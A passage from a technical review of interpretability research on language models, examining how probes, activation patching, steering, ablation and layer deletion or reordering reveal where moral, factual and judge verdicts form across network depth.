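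In Mistral and Llama, the projections onto each probe's direction correlated with its labels at above 0.85 at virtually every layer. Qwen looks different. Shi measured the separation there with the Fisher ratio J, the squared distance between the two class averages divided by the sum of the class variances. It peaked sharply at layer 10 of 28, at 5.58, and fell below 1 by layer 15. Part of that sharpness comes from the measure. For two classes of equal size and spread, J and the correlation r are related by

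$$r^2 = \frac{J}{J + 2}$$

so a fall in J from 5.58 to 1 corresponds to a fall in r from 0.86 to 0.58. That is still a real decline, but it is much less dramatic than the ratio suggests. The correlations may also be somewhat too high. Shi calculated those for Qwen's layer 10 on the 720 training examples, and each probe had 3,584 weights. If the curves for Mistral and Llama also use training examples, overfitting could help to keep them flat, and shuffled labels would show by how much.

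The surface controls cast more doubt on what the framing probe had learned. On ordinary test questions, the layer-10 probe and a classifier based on word counts both scored 100%. Shi then wrote 32 questions with new phrasings:

| Method | Correct on new phrasings |
|---|---|
| Hand-written keyword rules | 24 of 32 |
| Probe at layer 10 | 19 of 32 |
| Single-word counts | 16 of 32 |
| Word-pair counts | 14 of 32 |

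Someone guessing would get 19 or more right about one time in five. In another test, Shi held out one source of questions at a time. The probe scored at least 90% on three sources but only 52% on the fourth, where both framings began with nearly the same words. Shi concludes only that the models are sensitive to the style of the question, and does not claim that they reason by rules or by consequences.

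An answer that a probe can read from the hidden states is not necessarily the model's verdict. At layer 10 of Qwen, the acceptability probe recovered the correct label for all 240 test questions, but the model answered only 61% of them correctly. Either the wording of the questions gave the label away, or the hidden state contained an answer that the model often failed to give.

### Two best layers, far apart

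The layer where probes work best can be at very different depths in two models of similar size. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), models judged moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Probes predicted this division from the hidden state at the step's last token. They were scored by the KL divergence between their prediction and the other model's division, so lower is better.

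| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without hidden states | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Best layer | 63 of 81 | 17 of 81 |
| Score at best layer | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Layers within 0.005 of the best | 26 | 14 |
| An early layer | 0.146 at layer 6 | 0.148 at layer 1 |

Probes at many layers scored similarly well, which makes it hard to sustain Huang and colleagues' suggestion that Llama represents moral reasoning after extensive processing, while Qwen establishes the relevant theory early and refines it later. Llama's layer 50 scored 0.1241 and layer 63 scored 0.1234, a tiny difference for a test set of 75 scenarios. All 26 of the nearly optimal layers kept at least 86% of the best layer's improvement over the baseline. A slightly different test set could easily have put the peak at another layer. In Qwen, training failed for 23 probes from layer 57 onwards, so we don't know how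 readable the information was there.

A sharp stage boundary should produce poor probe scores up to some layer and good ones after it. The information could then stay readable to the end, so a plateau doesn't rule out a boundary, but we should look for one where the scores improve rather than where they peak. In Qwen, the probe at layer 1 already showed about 60% of the best layer's improvement. In Llama, the probe at layer 6 showed more than a third. Most of Qwen's improvement therefore came before the model could have done much reasoning about the step.

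Vocabulary is a likely source of that early success. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has written the whole step, perhaps with words such as "duty" or "consequences", and the labels come from the same text. The probes therefore measure how well the model represents an argument it has already written, not the depth at which a single forward pass reaches a moral verdict.

Huang and colleagues roughly estimated that changing the hidden states would reduce switching between theories most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, which were not the layers where probes were most accurate. They calculated this from saved states without running the rest of the model, and treat it only as a sign that probe accuracy at a layer doesn't predict how much changing that layer affects switching.

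### Moral content, other norms and the word "morally"

Some supposedly moral components respond mainly to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 models on short, incomplete phrases such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". The researchers compared moral phrases with phrases about prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and with descriptions in which nobody's conduct is at issue. Five people who didn't know the intended categories checked the phrases.

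Part of the study used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few learned features. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, 91 features seemed to distinguish moral from neutral prompts. Liga and colleagues then exchanged the endings of the prompts and measured the features' average activation:

| Content of the prompt | Ends in "morally" | Neutral ending, such as "typically" |
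|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

A prompt's ending makes far more difference than its content. A probe trained on prompts with their original endings could have reached high accuracy by detecting a single word.

The models represent what kind of norm is at stake. A classifier correctly identified which of the five standards a phrase involved in 83% of cases, using only the output of ten attention heads that influence moral answers. It did equally well with ten heads chosen at random. This information is therefore available in many places, and finding it in a component is little evidence of what that component does. A stricter test used pairs of phrases that differ only in who bears the risk, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. A classifier trained on the main phrases picked out the moral version, the one that endangers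 someone else, in 90% of these pairs, which vocabulary alone can hardly explain.

Liga and colleagues used patching instead of probes to find the depth at which a verdict forms. They copied the last position's hidden state from the run on the better version of a phrase, such as comforting the child, into the run on the worse version, and looked for the first layer at which this restored half of the difference between the two verdicts. With "morally" in the prompt, that layer was the same for moral and other norms in seven of the 14 models and differed by one in six more. Without the word, it was the same in 11. The results show no sign that models generally form one kind of judgment before the other.

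The word "morally" had a much larger effect. The last position reached the halfway point at a median depth of 0.67 with the word and 0.53 without it. Researchers who used only prompts ending in "morally" could easily mistake this delay for a property of moral thought.

In the same experiment, patching the words that differed between the two versions still restored half of the difference in the verdict up to a depth of about 0.25. So the information was at those words long before it reached the end of the phrase. A probe that reads only the last position might show a moral concept appearing in the middle of the network when part of the change is that information has moved to that position.

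Liga and colleagues fitted the Jacobian lens to eight smaller models. It distinguished moral from other norms best at 60 to 90% of the way through the layers. Removing the direction it found for moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral phrase by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. The models seem to use this information, but most of the verdict doesn't depend on it.

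### Early peaks that do not last

An early peak in probe accuracy can be misleading. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied jealousy in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They split jealousy into two factors, whether the other person does better and whether the activity matters to the narrator's sense of self. In one pair of stories, the narrator sings off-key, and the next singer either sounds like a professional or forgets the words.

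Their probe is simpler than a trained classifier. At each layer, they subtracted the hidden state for the low version of each story from that for the high version, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then counted how often the high version lay further along that direction in pairs left out of the average. This percentage fluctuated widely in the early layers, rose in the middle and settled near 100% in the middle-to-late layers.

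For some factors, accuracy also peaked in very early layers. Probes trained on those layers did poorly when Shou and Guan applied them to later ones. Shou and Guan suspect that the early probes had picked up superficial features such as sentence length. A change of coordinates between layers could also make the transfer fail, but it wouldn't explain why accuracy fluctuates, because a new probe trained at each layer would adapt to the new coordinates. If accuracy is high at one early layer and a new probe does badly a few layers later, the first probe probably relied on something fragile. Testing the early probes on stories of equal length would check more directly whether they rely on length.

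Shou and Guan also found that the weights of the two factors shift gradually. From the middle layers onwards, the narrator's stake in the activity counted for more and the other person's success for relatively less. They compare this with a psychological account in which another person's success triggers jealousy and personal relevance then intensifies it. But in Llama and Gemma, relevance had the larger weight from the start, so the layers don't follow that order. There is also no obvious point where one stage ends and another begins.

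A probe at an early layer might pass every control and still detect only one of the facts a judgment depends on. In another of the stories, a baseball player stays on the bench while a teammate becomes the starting pitcher. A probe could detect the teammate's success at an early layer. But whether the player is jealous also depends on whether he dreamed of that position or joined the team only for course credit, and the model may not combine the two facts until a much later layer.

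## When changing a hidden state changes the verdict

A probe only reads a hidden state, so it can't show whether later layers use the information it finds. To test that, researchers edit the state and check whether the verdict changes. In several 2026 studies, such edits start to change the verdict around the middle of the network. The results differ on whether the verdict becomes readable to a probe before or after that point.

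### Patching, steering and ablation

Most edits take one of three forms:

$$\text{patching: } h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell^{\mathrm{source}} \qquad \text{steering: } h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha u \qquad \text{ablation: } h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - (u \cdot h_\ell)\,u$$

Here u is a vector of length one and α sets the strength of the push. For the question about Illinois, u could point from the average hidden state for "Chicago" to the average hidden state for "Springfield". Steering would push the hidden state towards "Springfield", while ablation would remove its component along u and leave the rest.

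A patch tests only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying states from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while copying them from an Italian translation shows where it handles the language.

The result also depends on which run supplies the state. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into one with a wrong answer tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary. These tests can give opposite results. If either of two attention heads can supply "Springfield" by itself, restoring one head is sufficient, but breaking one doesn't change the answer. If the model needs "capital" from one head and "Illinois" from another, breaking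 either makes the answer wrong, but restoring only one doesn't correct it.

A patched state also contains the results of all the layers before it. If a patch at layer 20 restores "Springfield", then the information the later layers needed had reached that position by layer 20. The model may have computed it much earlier.

### What counts as a convincing edit

Any large enough disturbance can change a verdict, so researchers compare their edit with a random one of the same size. This is a fairly weak test, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any particular direction the model uses, so a random edit hardly pushes the state towards any specific answer. A harder test is to edit the state towards a third answer. If pushes towards "Peoria" and "Springfield" each produce the matching answer, the edits do more than disrupt the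 original one.

A late edit may succeed only because it writes the answer into the output. After the last layer, only the final readout remains, so an edit there can add directly to the log-odds. If the log-odds for Springfield are −1 and the edit adds 3, they become 2 and the verdict changes to Springfield, regardless of what the model computed. Copying the whole final state from another run always reproduces that run's output. The depth at which an edit starts to work is therefore much more informative than its success rate near the end.

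Counting flipped verdicts can also mislead. If Springfield leads by 2.5, an edit that reduces the lead by 2.4 counts as a failure, while one that reduces it by 2.6 counts as a success. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the log-odds for this reason. But an edit that damages the model indiscriminately also narrows the gap between the two answers, which looks like progress towards whichever one was behind.

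An edit may also produce the expected verdict through a route the model never normally takes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common edits produce hidden states unlike the model's own. These states can be harmless, but they can also activate otherwise inactive pathways. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Makelov and colleagues constructed such a case, and that researchers have since argued about how often it happens in practice.

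A two-number example shows how it can happen. Suppose the first number records which state a question is about, but no later layer reads it. The second number is always zero, but would change the verdict if it weren't. A researcher copies only the component along (1, 1) from a source state (1, 0) into a target state (−1, 0):

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the verdict changes. The edit looks like evidence that the model uses the first number, which it actually ignores. An automated search for directions that flip the verdict could easily find this one. Copying a whole hidden state reduces this risk because the state comes from a real run, but the copied state can still conflict with the unedited states at other positions.

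Finally, an effect measured by editing one component may not hold after another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, test this with four runs. Write Y for the log-odds, u for a replacement output of an earlier component, v for a replacement output of a later one, and 0 for an unedited output:

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

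If T is zero, the later component's effect is the same whether or not the earlier one has changed. The researchers measured T for pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small that help to choose between two names. In a typical run, T was only 2.6% of the later head's usual effect, although it was much higher in individual cases. But they fixed the later head's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier head changes what the later one computes.

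### Judges change their verdict before a lens can read it

The broadest evidence on when edits start to change the verdict comes from models that compare two responses and pick the better one. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 41 of these judges, running each one on pairs of responses in both the original and reversed order. They then took the hidden state at the position where the verdict starts in the reversed run and copied it into the original run.

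They patched hidden states at ten depths, using 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and looked for the shallowest depth at which more than half of the verdicts flipped. The median of these depths was 0.58, while the logit lens first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patch flipped more than half of the verdicts at an earlier layer than the one where the lens first matched the final verdict.

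Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the middle layers may hold the deciding information in a form that later layers can use but a lens can't yet decode. That information need not be a finished verdict. The copied state might represent that the second response is longer, or that the first contains an error. The patch shows only that, by a depth of about 0.58, the last position holds enough information to determine the verdict, and that the later layers don't restore the original verdict from the unedited text.

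The depth is approximate, and Mukherjee and Sitaram don't describe comparing this patch with a random edit of equal size. That comparison would make the test stronger, because an edit that merely scrambled a choice between two responses would flip about half the verdicts, and with eight pairs it would pass the test by luck about 36% of the time. Scrambling probably isn't the main explanation, though, since the copied states come from real runs and the result was stable across three random seeds.

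Their other edits do have such a comparison. Removing the attention heads most responsible for position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. The effect of steering grew with depth, from 0.13 per unit of added strength at depth 0.2 to 1.70 at depth 0.9. This doesn't show that judges decide late, because we would expect the same pattern if steering at a later layer simply had fewer layers left to pass through.

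The same study found that judges' hidden states contain information that their verdicts don't reflect. On a benchmark where the more appealing response is deliberately the worse one, 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the judges' hidden states agreed 84.6% of the time. But always choosing the shorter response would score 79.9%, so much of the probe's success could come from length. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels.

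The 68.6% figure is the better estimate of what the states contain beyond surface cues, but it doesn't show that the judges had identified the right answer. The probe learned from human labels which parts of the state to weigh, and the judges may never have used those parts that way. The depth at which patching first flipped a judge's verdict also had almost no relation to how much the probe improved on that judge, with a correlation of 0.06. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore don't claim that the judges used the preference the probe decoded.

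### One evaluator and several output formats

If a judge reaches an evaluation before it chooses an output token, different answer formats might share that evaluation. This matters because a model's answers can seem inconsistent across formats. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

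In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five models. They identified the connections that carry the difference between high and low ratings, and those that carry the difference between categorical labels such as "Yes" and "No". The overlap, which they call the Latent Evaluator, lies mostly in the middle-to-late layers. The remaining connections, which they call Task Formatters, convert the evaluation into a particular kind of answer and lie mostly near the end.

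To test whether the overlap carries the evaluation, they recorded its activations while a model processed a prompt that called for five stars, then inserted them while the model processed a prompt that called for a negative label. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that switched to the positive label.

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Reviews | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
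| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 4 | – | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5 |

The results for Qwen2.5-7B are good evidence of a shared evaluation. The model always answered with a label that the new format allowed. Inserting activations from a one-star prompt would help rule out a general push towards "Yes", because those activations should leave the negative label in place.

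In the other models, the transfer mostly failed. It changed fewer than one verdict in ten in 11 of the 24 combinations, and some of the remaining figures come from 26 pairs or fewer. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to formatters that don't accept the inserted pattern. They acknowledge that the pattern might instead be specific to the rating format, which would make the evaluator less shared than its name suggests. They favour the first explanation, partly because pushing the state along a single direction moved the output in some cases where inserting the whole pattern didn't.

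They also set the Latent Evaluator's outputs to zero, and the models' ratings collapsed. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical knowledge questions also fell, from 78% to 48%, while removing an equally large random set of components lowered it to 20%. So removing the evaluator did less damage to knowledge than random removal in that model, but its effects went well beyond judging. The effect was more specific to judging in Gemma-3-27B, where removing the evaluator's three feed-forward blocks hardly affected the knowledge tests. In Gemma-3-12B, however, removing the evaluator damaged clinical knowledge much more than removing random components did.

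This makes it plausible that some models separate evaluating from formatting, which would be a functional stage. It also fits the earlier finding that replacing letter option labels with roman numerals changes how late Qwen's accuracy rises.

### A jump in the middle layers

For factual questions, editing a hidden state begins to change the answer at about the layer where the answer suddenly becomes much easier to read from the state. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" At each layer, Rana computed a centroid for each answer (a country, city, language or sport) by averaging the last-position states of all training questions to which a model had given that answer.

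For a new question, the answer counts as readable if the hidden state lies closer to the centroid of the model's own answer than to any other centroid of the same kind. In each model, the share of readable answers jumped at a single layer:

| Model | Layer of the jump | Depth | Readable just before | Readable at the jump | Wrong answers corrected at depth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 32% | 71% | 97% |
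| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 0.71 | 28% | 67% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 0.62 | 35% | 83% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 0.62 | 35% | 74% | 83% |

A country's centroid from questions about people also identified that country in questions about towns and films, so the centroids don't just reflect the wording. The centroids also seem to reflect more than the output word, because removing the unembedding directions of all 62 answers left readability in Llama-3.1-8B at 94% late in the network.

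The last column comes from edits to questions the models had answered wrongly. Rana added the difference between the right answer's centroid and the given answer's centroid to the state:

$$h' = h + (c_{\mathrm{right}} - c_{\mathrm{given}})$$

At depth 0.9, edits towards the right answer corrected 83 to 97% of the wrong answers. Random edits of the same size changed the reply in 14 to 34% of cases but produced the right answer in only 2 to 4%. Edits towards a third answer produced that answer 82 to 95% of the time. At every tested depth before the jump, edits towards the right answer corrected at most 1%.

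The late success rates are the weakest part of this evidence. At depth 0.9 the edit is 42 to 49% as long as the state, and Rana acknowledges that the edit could write the answer directly. The random and third-answer controls can't rule this out, because such an edit would pass both. Removing the unembedding directions from the edits, as Rana did when measuring readability, would be a better test.

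The failure of early edits is more informative, and their small size doesn't explain it. Just before the jump, edits of 5 to 8% of the state's length corrected almost no wrong answers, while edits of similar size at the next tested depth corrected 4 to 16%. Rana also tried much larger early edits in Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 10, where the jump occurs, an edit of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of wrong answers. At layers 3, 6 and 8, even an edit of 44% corrected at most 4%, no better than a random edit of the same size.

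These results leave only a little room for later layers to revise the answer. At the jump, the nearest centroid already belongs to the model's final answer in 67 to 83% of cases. When the model gets an open question wrong but chooses correctly from a list of options, the right answer is often a close second, but the later layers don't move it into first place.

### Has the model decided, or has the answer arrived?

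Rana suggests that early edits may fail because the answer reaches the last position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there. For example, the model might retrieve "Argentina" at the words "Aníbal Ponce" in an earlier layer, and attention might then copy it to the end of the question. The jump would then mark where the answer is copied rather than where the model decides on it.

Rana hasn't tested this, but it has some support. Earlier work on factual recall found that attention heads extract the answer from information that has moved to the last position. When Liga and colleagues patched moral phrases, they also found the deciding information at earlier words before it reached the last position.

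An early edit stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels or outweighs it, so "overwrites" isn't quite the right word. The large edit at layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B should still have been substantial at layer 10, where a much smaller edit worked.

A simpler explanation for its failure is that the direction was wrong. Before the jump, the centroids may differ because of clues such as whether a name sounds Japanese. Those clues make the answer partly readable, but pushing the state along them wouldn't supply an answer that later layers can use. Adding the layer-10 difference at layer 8 would test this. If that changed the verdict, later layers could use an answer at that position as soon as one was present, which would make it more plausible that the answer normally arrives there late.

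A more direct test would edit the states at the person's name. If edits there changed the answer in early layers but stopped working around the jump, while edits at the last position started working, most of the jump would be the transport of information from the name to the last position. Some of it could still be a decision. The states at "Aníbal Ponce" may represent a citizenship, a birthplace and a language, and the attention head that brings "Argentina" to the last position may, in the same operation, select which of them answers the question.

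### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Training can change whether a property affects the verdict while leaving the property about equally easy to decode. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared Gemma-3-4B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each, and asked whether the actions were justified.

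| | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the framing | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average change in the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and "Yes" minus "No" at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The cosine measures how closely the average difference between the two kinds of account aligns with the unembedding direction that separates "Yes" from "No". Before tuning, these two directions are almost perpendicular at every layer.

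In the tuned model, Konrad and colleagues also edited the hidden states to show that they influence the verdict. When they copied the state from the condemning account into the run on the sympathetic one at layer 20 of 34, the log-odds moved 89% of the way to their value for the condemning account. Copying in the other direction moved them 52% of the way. Konrad and colleagues suggest that the effects differ because the model already leans towards condemnation in these dilemmas, so a condemning state pushes it further the same way.

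They also tested whether this edit merely writes the answer. At layer 20, they took four directions that capture most of the framing difference, made them perpendicular to "Yes" minus "No", and removed them. This shrank the difference between the two verdicts by 82%. Removing the most effective of 20 random sets of four directions shrank it by 23%, and removing "Yes" minus "No" shrank it by only 20%. So at that depth, the framing influences the verdict mostly through information that isn't yet in the form of an answer.

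For the model before tuning, the evidence is that its answers hardly changed between the two accounts. Konrad and colleagues report patching only for the tuned version, but patching between the accounts couldn't have shown much in the untuned one, because there was almost no difference to transfer. The average shift was small, and its confidence interval implies that individual dilemmas typically shifted by only about 0.6 in either direction, so the average isn't hiding large effects that cancel out.

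A less interesting possible explanation is that a model without instruction tuning may not treat the prompt as a "Yes" or "No" question, so its log-odds might barely respond to any fact in the text. Asking it simple factual questions in the same format would test this. If it answered those correctly but its verdicts still didn't depend on the framing, the result would be specific to moral judgment. Otherwise, instruction tuning may have taught the model to give verdicts in this format, making its log-odds respond to the text in general, including the framing.

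Either way, a probe of the earlier version alone would have given no hint that the framing barely affected its verdict.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing features that both a probe and the model's output relied on flipped many more answers than removing the same number of features, in the same model, that only the probe relied on.

### Why the judge and centroid studies disagree

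In the judges, editing works long before a lens can read the verdict. In the factual questions, the answer is partly readable from early on, but edits do nothing until the jump. These results seem to put influence and readability in opposite orders, but the studies measured different things:

| | Judges | Answer centroids |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | One of two responses | One of 10 to 24 answers of the same kind |
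| Readout | Lens for the verdict token | Nearest average state |
| Edit | Whole state from another run | Difference between two average states |
| Edits start to work | Median depth of 0.58 | From the jump, at 0.47 to 0.71 |
| Readout works | Median depth of 0.91 | Weakly from early on, strongly from the jump |

The studies largely agree about when edits at the last position start to work, and disagree mostly about when the verdict becomes readable. A lens can read the verdict only in a form close to the output token, while a centroid only requires questions with the same answer to have similar states. Centroids can therefore detect an answer earlier than a lens can. They can also detect clues to the answer, which probably explains why they partly work before the jump, when edits still fail.

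The edits also transfer different information. Copying a whole state transfers everything that differs between two runs, including information the model hasn't yet turned into a verdict, while the difference between two centroids contains only what questions with the same answer have in common. If the last position holds the information needed for an answer before it holds the answer, copying the whole state could change the verdict at a layer where shifting between centroids doesn't.

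Gemma's response to moral framing shows a pattern similar to the judges'. Copying the whole hidden state changes the verdict at layer 20 (depth 0.59), but the logit lens shows almost no difference between the two framings until after that layer. This makes it less likely that the order is specific to comparing two responses.

But a better readout might not close the whole gap in the judges. On easy items, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the tuned lens read the verdict no earlier than the logit lens, although a lens trained on general text may miss a distinction that matters only for judging. The obvious next experiment is to build a centroid for each of the judges' own verdicts, "first response" and "second response", and use the centroids to read and edit the states. If they identified the verdict at a depth of about 0.58, the late reading at 0.91 would be a limitation of the lens. If they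 didn't, but whole-state patches at that depth still changed the verdict, the judges' states would probably contain the information that determines the verdict before they contain the verdict itself.

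## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or repeated

Besides changing the hidden states that pass between layers, researchers can delete a layer, swap it with its neighbour or run it twice. If the layers form ordered stages with different functions, the damage should depend on which layers they change. Swapping two layers with the same function should do little harm, but deleting the only layer that performs a function, or moving it ahead of the layers it depends on, should do a lot.

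In the toy transformer whose two layers multiply their input by A₁ and A₂, only one term of the scores, xA₁A₂W_U, passes through both layers. Deleting layer 1 removes this term and the term that passes through layer 1 alone. Swapping the layers only changes A₁A₂ to A₂A₁. A harmless swap therefore means that neither layer depends much on the other's output, or that their combined effect is about the same in either order. A harmless deletion is harder to interpret, because the layer may have contributed little or the rest of the model may have compensated.

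### Deleting and swapping single layers

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested removing a layer and swapping two adjacent layers at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining. Models with more layers were more robust. A 2025 revision extended the paper's other measurements to 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

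The ends of the network were the exception. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions, which became spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but mostly left GPT-2's predictions unchanged. In the middle, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one.

These results give mixed support to the idea of stages. The first layer clearly does something that no other layer can replace, which is good evidence for a functional stage. But Lad and colleagues see it more as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so removing it gives every later layer unfamiliar input. Most of the network's layers are in the middle, and the results there count against a strict order, at least between neighbouring layers.

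### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins fragments and neighbouring words into units such as names | Deleting the first layer is catastrophic; early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | Probes for a word's sense in context improve up to the middle layers, while the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
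| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, the logit lens approaches the final output and neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the lens's predictions become more concentrated |

They identified the promoting and suppressing neurons from the model's weights by multiplying each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix. For example, some neurons raise or lower the scores of tokens ending in "-ing".

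None of the four stages is a heuristic or a deliberation. Whether a model answered "Chicago" by association or worked out "Springfield" more carefully, it would still have to join the fragments of "Illinois", build up the meaning of the question, and promote and suppress candidate tokens.

The evidence for the stages varies in quality. Lad and colleagues measured local attention as the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens, and found that this share falls with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* points out that the fall could mean that later heads attend to tokens further back or that they spread their attention more widely.

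Lad and colleagues tested sharpening directly by running blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made the final predictions more concentrated, while repeating earlier blocks had less of this effect. Repeating layers at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. This is good evidence that late layers act on the prediction more directly than early ones. It is weaker evidence that they remove noise, because a layer that simply adds 0.3 to the leading answer's log-odds would add roughly 0.6 if it ran twice, which would also concentrate the prediction.

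On the family stories, the last layers mostly spread the predictions out again, so they don't sharpen predictions on every task, either. Curth and colleagues compare this with Lv and colleagues' earlier finding that the final layer counteracts overconfidence when a model recalls facts.

The deletion and swap curves show no clear boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. Lad and colleagues found better evidence of one in what swapped layers wrote to the residual stream in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. When a feed-forward block in the feature-engineering region ran one place early, its output was closer to the usual output of the block it replaced than to its own. Blocks in the second half mostly kept their usual output, which had little in common with their neighbours' output. So earlier blocks seem to respond to whatever the stream still lacks, while later ones seem more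 specialised. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries are fuzzy, several stages can overlap in one layer, and individual tokens may follow different paths.

### How much the order matters

Swapping neighbouring layers tests only the local order. A model could work after every such swap and still depend on its tenth layer coming well before its twentieth. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) ran a more demanding test, with all the middle layers in reverse or random order. Performance fell gradually, which shows that order matters to some extent, but both orders did better than skipping the same layers. The reordered layers evidently still contributed something, whereas reversed layers should have been useless or worse if each one needed the exact result of the one before.

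Tests on ordinary text may overstate this robustness, since many next tokens are easy to predict. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* notes that studies of skipped and swapped layers consistently find that mathematics is an exception. In one of them, Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, but this harmed its performance in mathematics. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also found that the result depends on the task and the measure. Shallow layers mattered most for retrieval and for the probabilities the model assigned to text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating answers.

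A written solution gives a damaged model many chances to go wrong, so failures on mathematical questions don't by themselves show that mathematics needs an ordered chain of layers. If each of 20 crucial tokens independently has a 95% chance of still being correct, the whole solution will be correct only 36% of the time. A fair comparison would use mathematical questions with single-token answers.

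### When later components make up for a missing one

A layer can matter more than the damage from deleting it suggests, because later components can change what they do to compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much it added directly to the top answer's score, then compared that with how far the score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt.

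Deleting a layer should have lowered the score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since deletion can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. Removing one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

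*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. In its worked example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, because the rest of the model makes up 0.3. On some tokens, the repair is so large that removing the head raises the score.

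Some of the repair needs no other component to take over. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream's vector, and the final normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. Write S for the normalisation's divisor before the removal and S′ for the divisor afterwards. The score changes by

$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\mathrm{head}}$$

If the score was 15 and the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Normalisation alone would then account for nearly all the repair in the example, though Rushing and Nanda estimate that it accounts for perhaps 30% in practice. Normalisation should matter much less for a choice between two answers, because both scores grow together. A 2% increase in a log-odds of 2.5 adds only 0.05.

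Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation for the rest. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried much of the verdict: giving them their values from a matching statement with the opposite answer cut the right verdict's lead by 53 to 57%. The researchers then weakened these neurons' signal in steps and measured how other components' contributions E changed:

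$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

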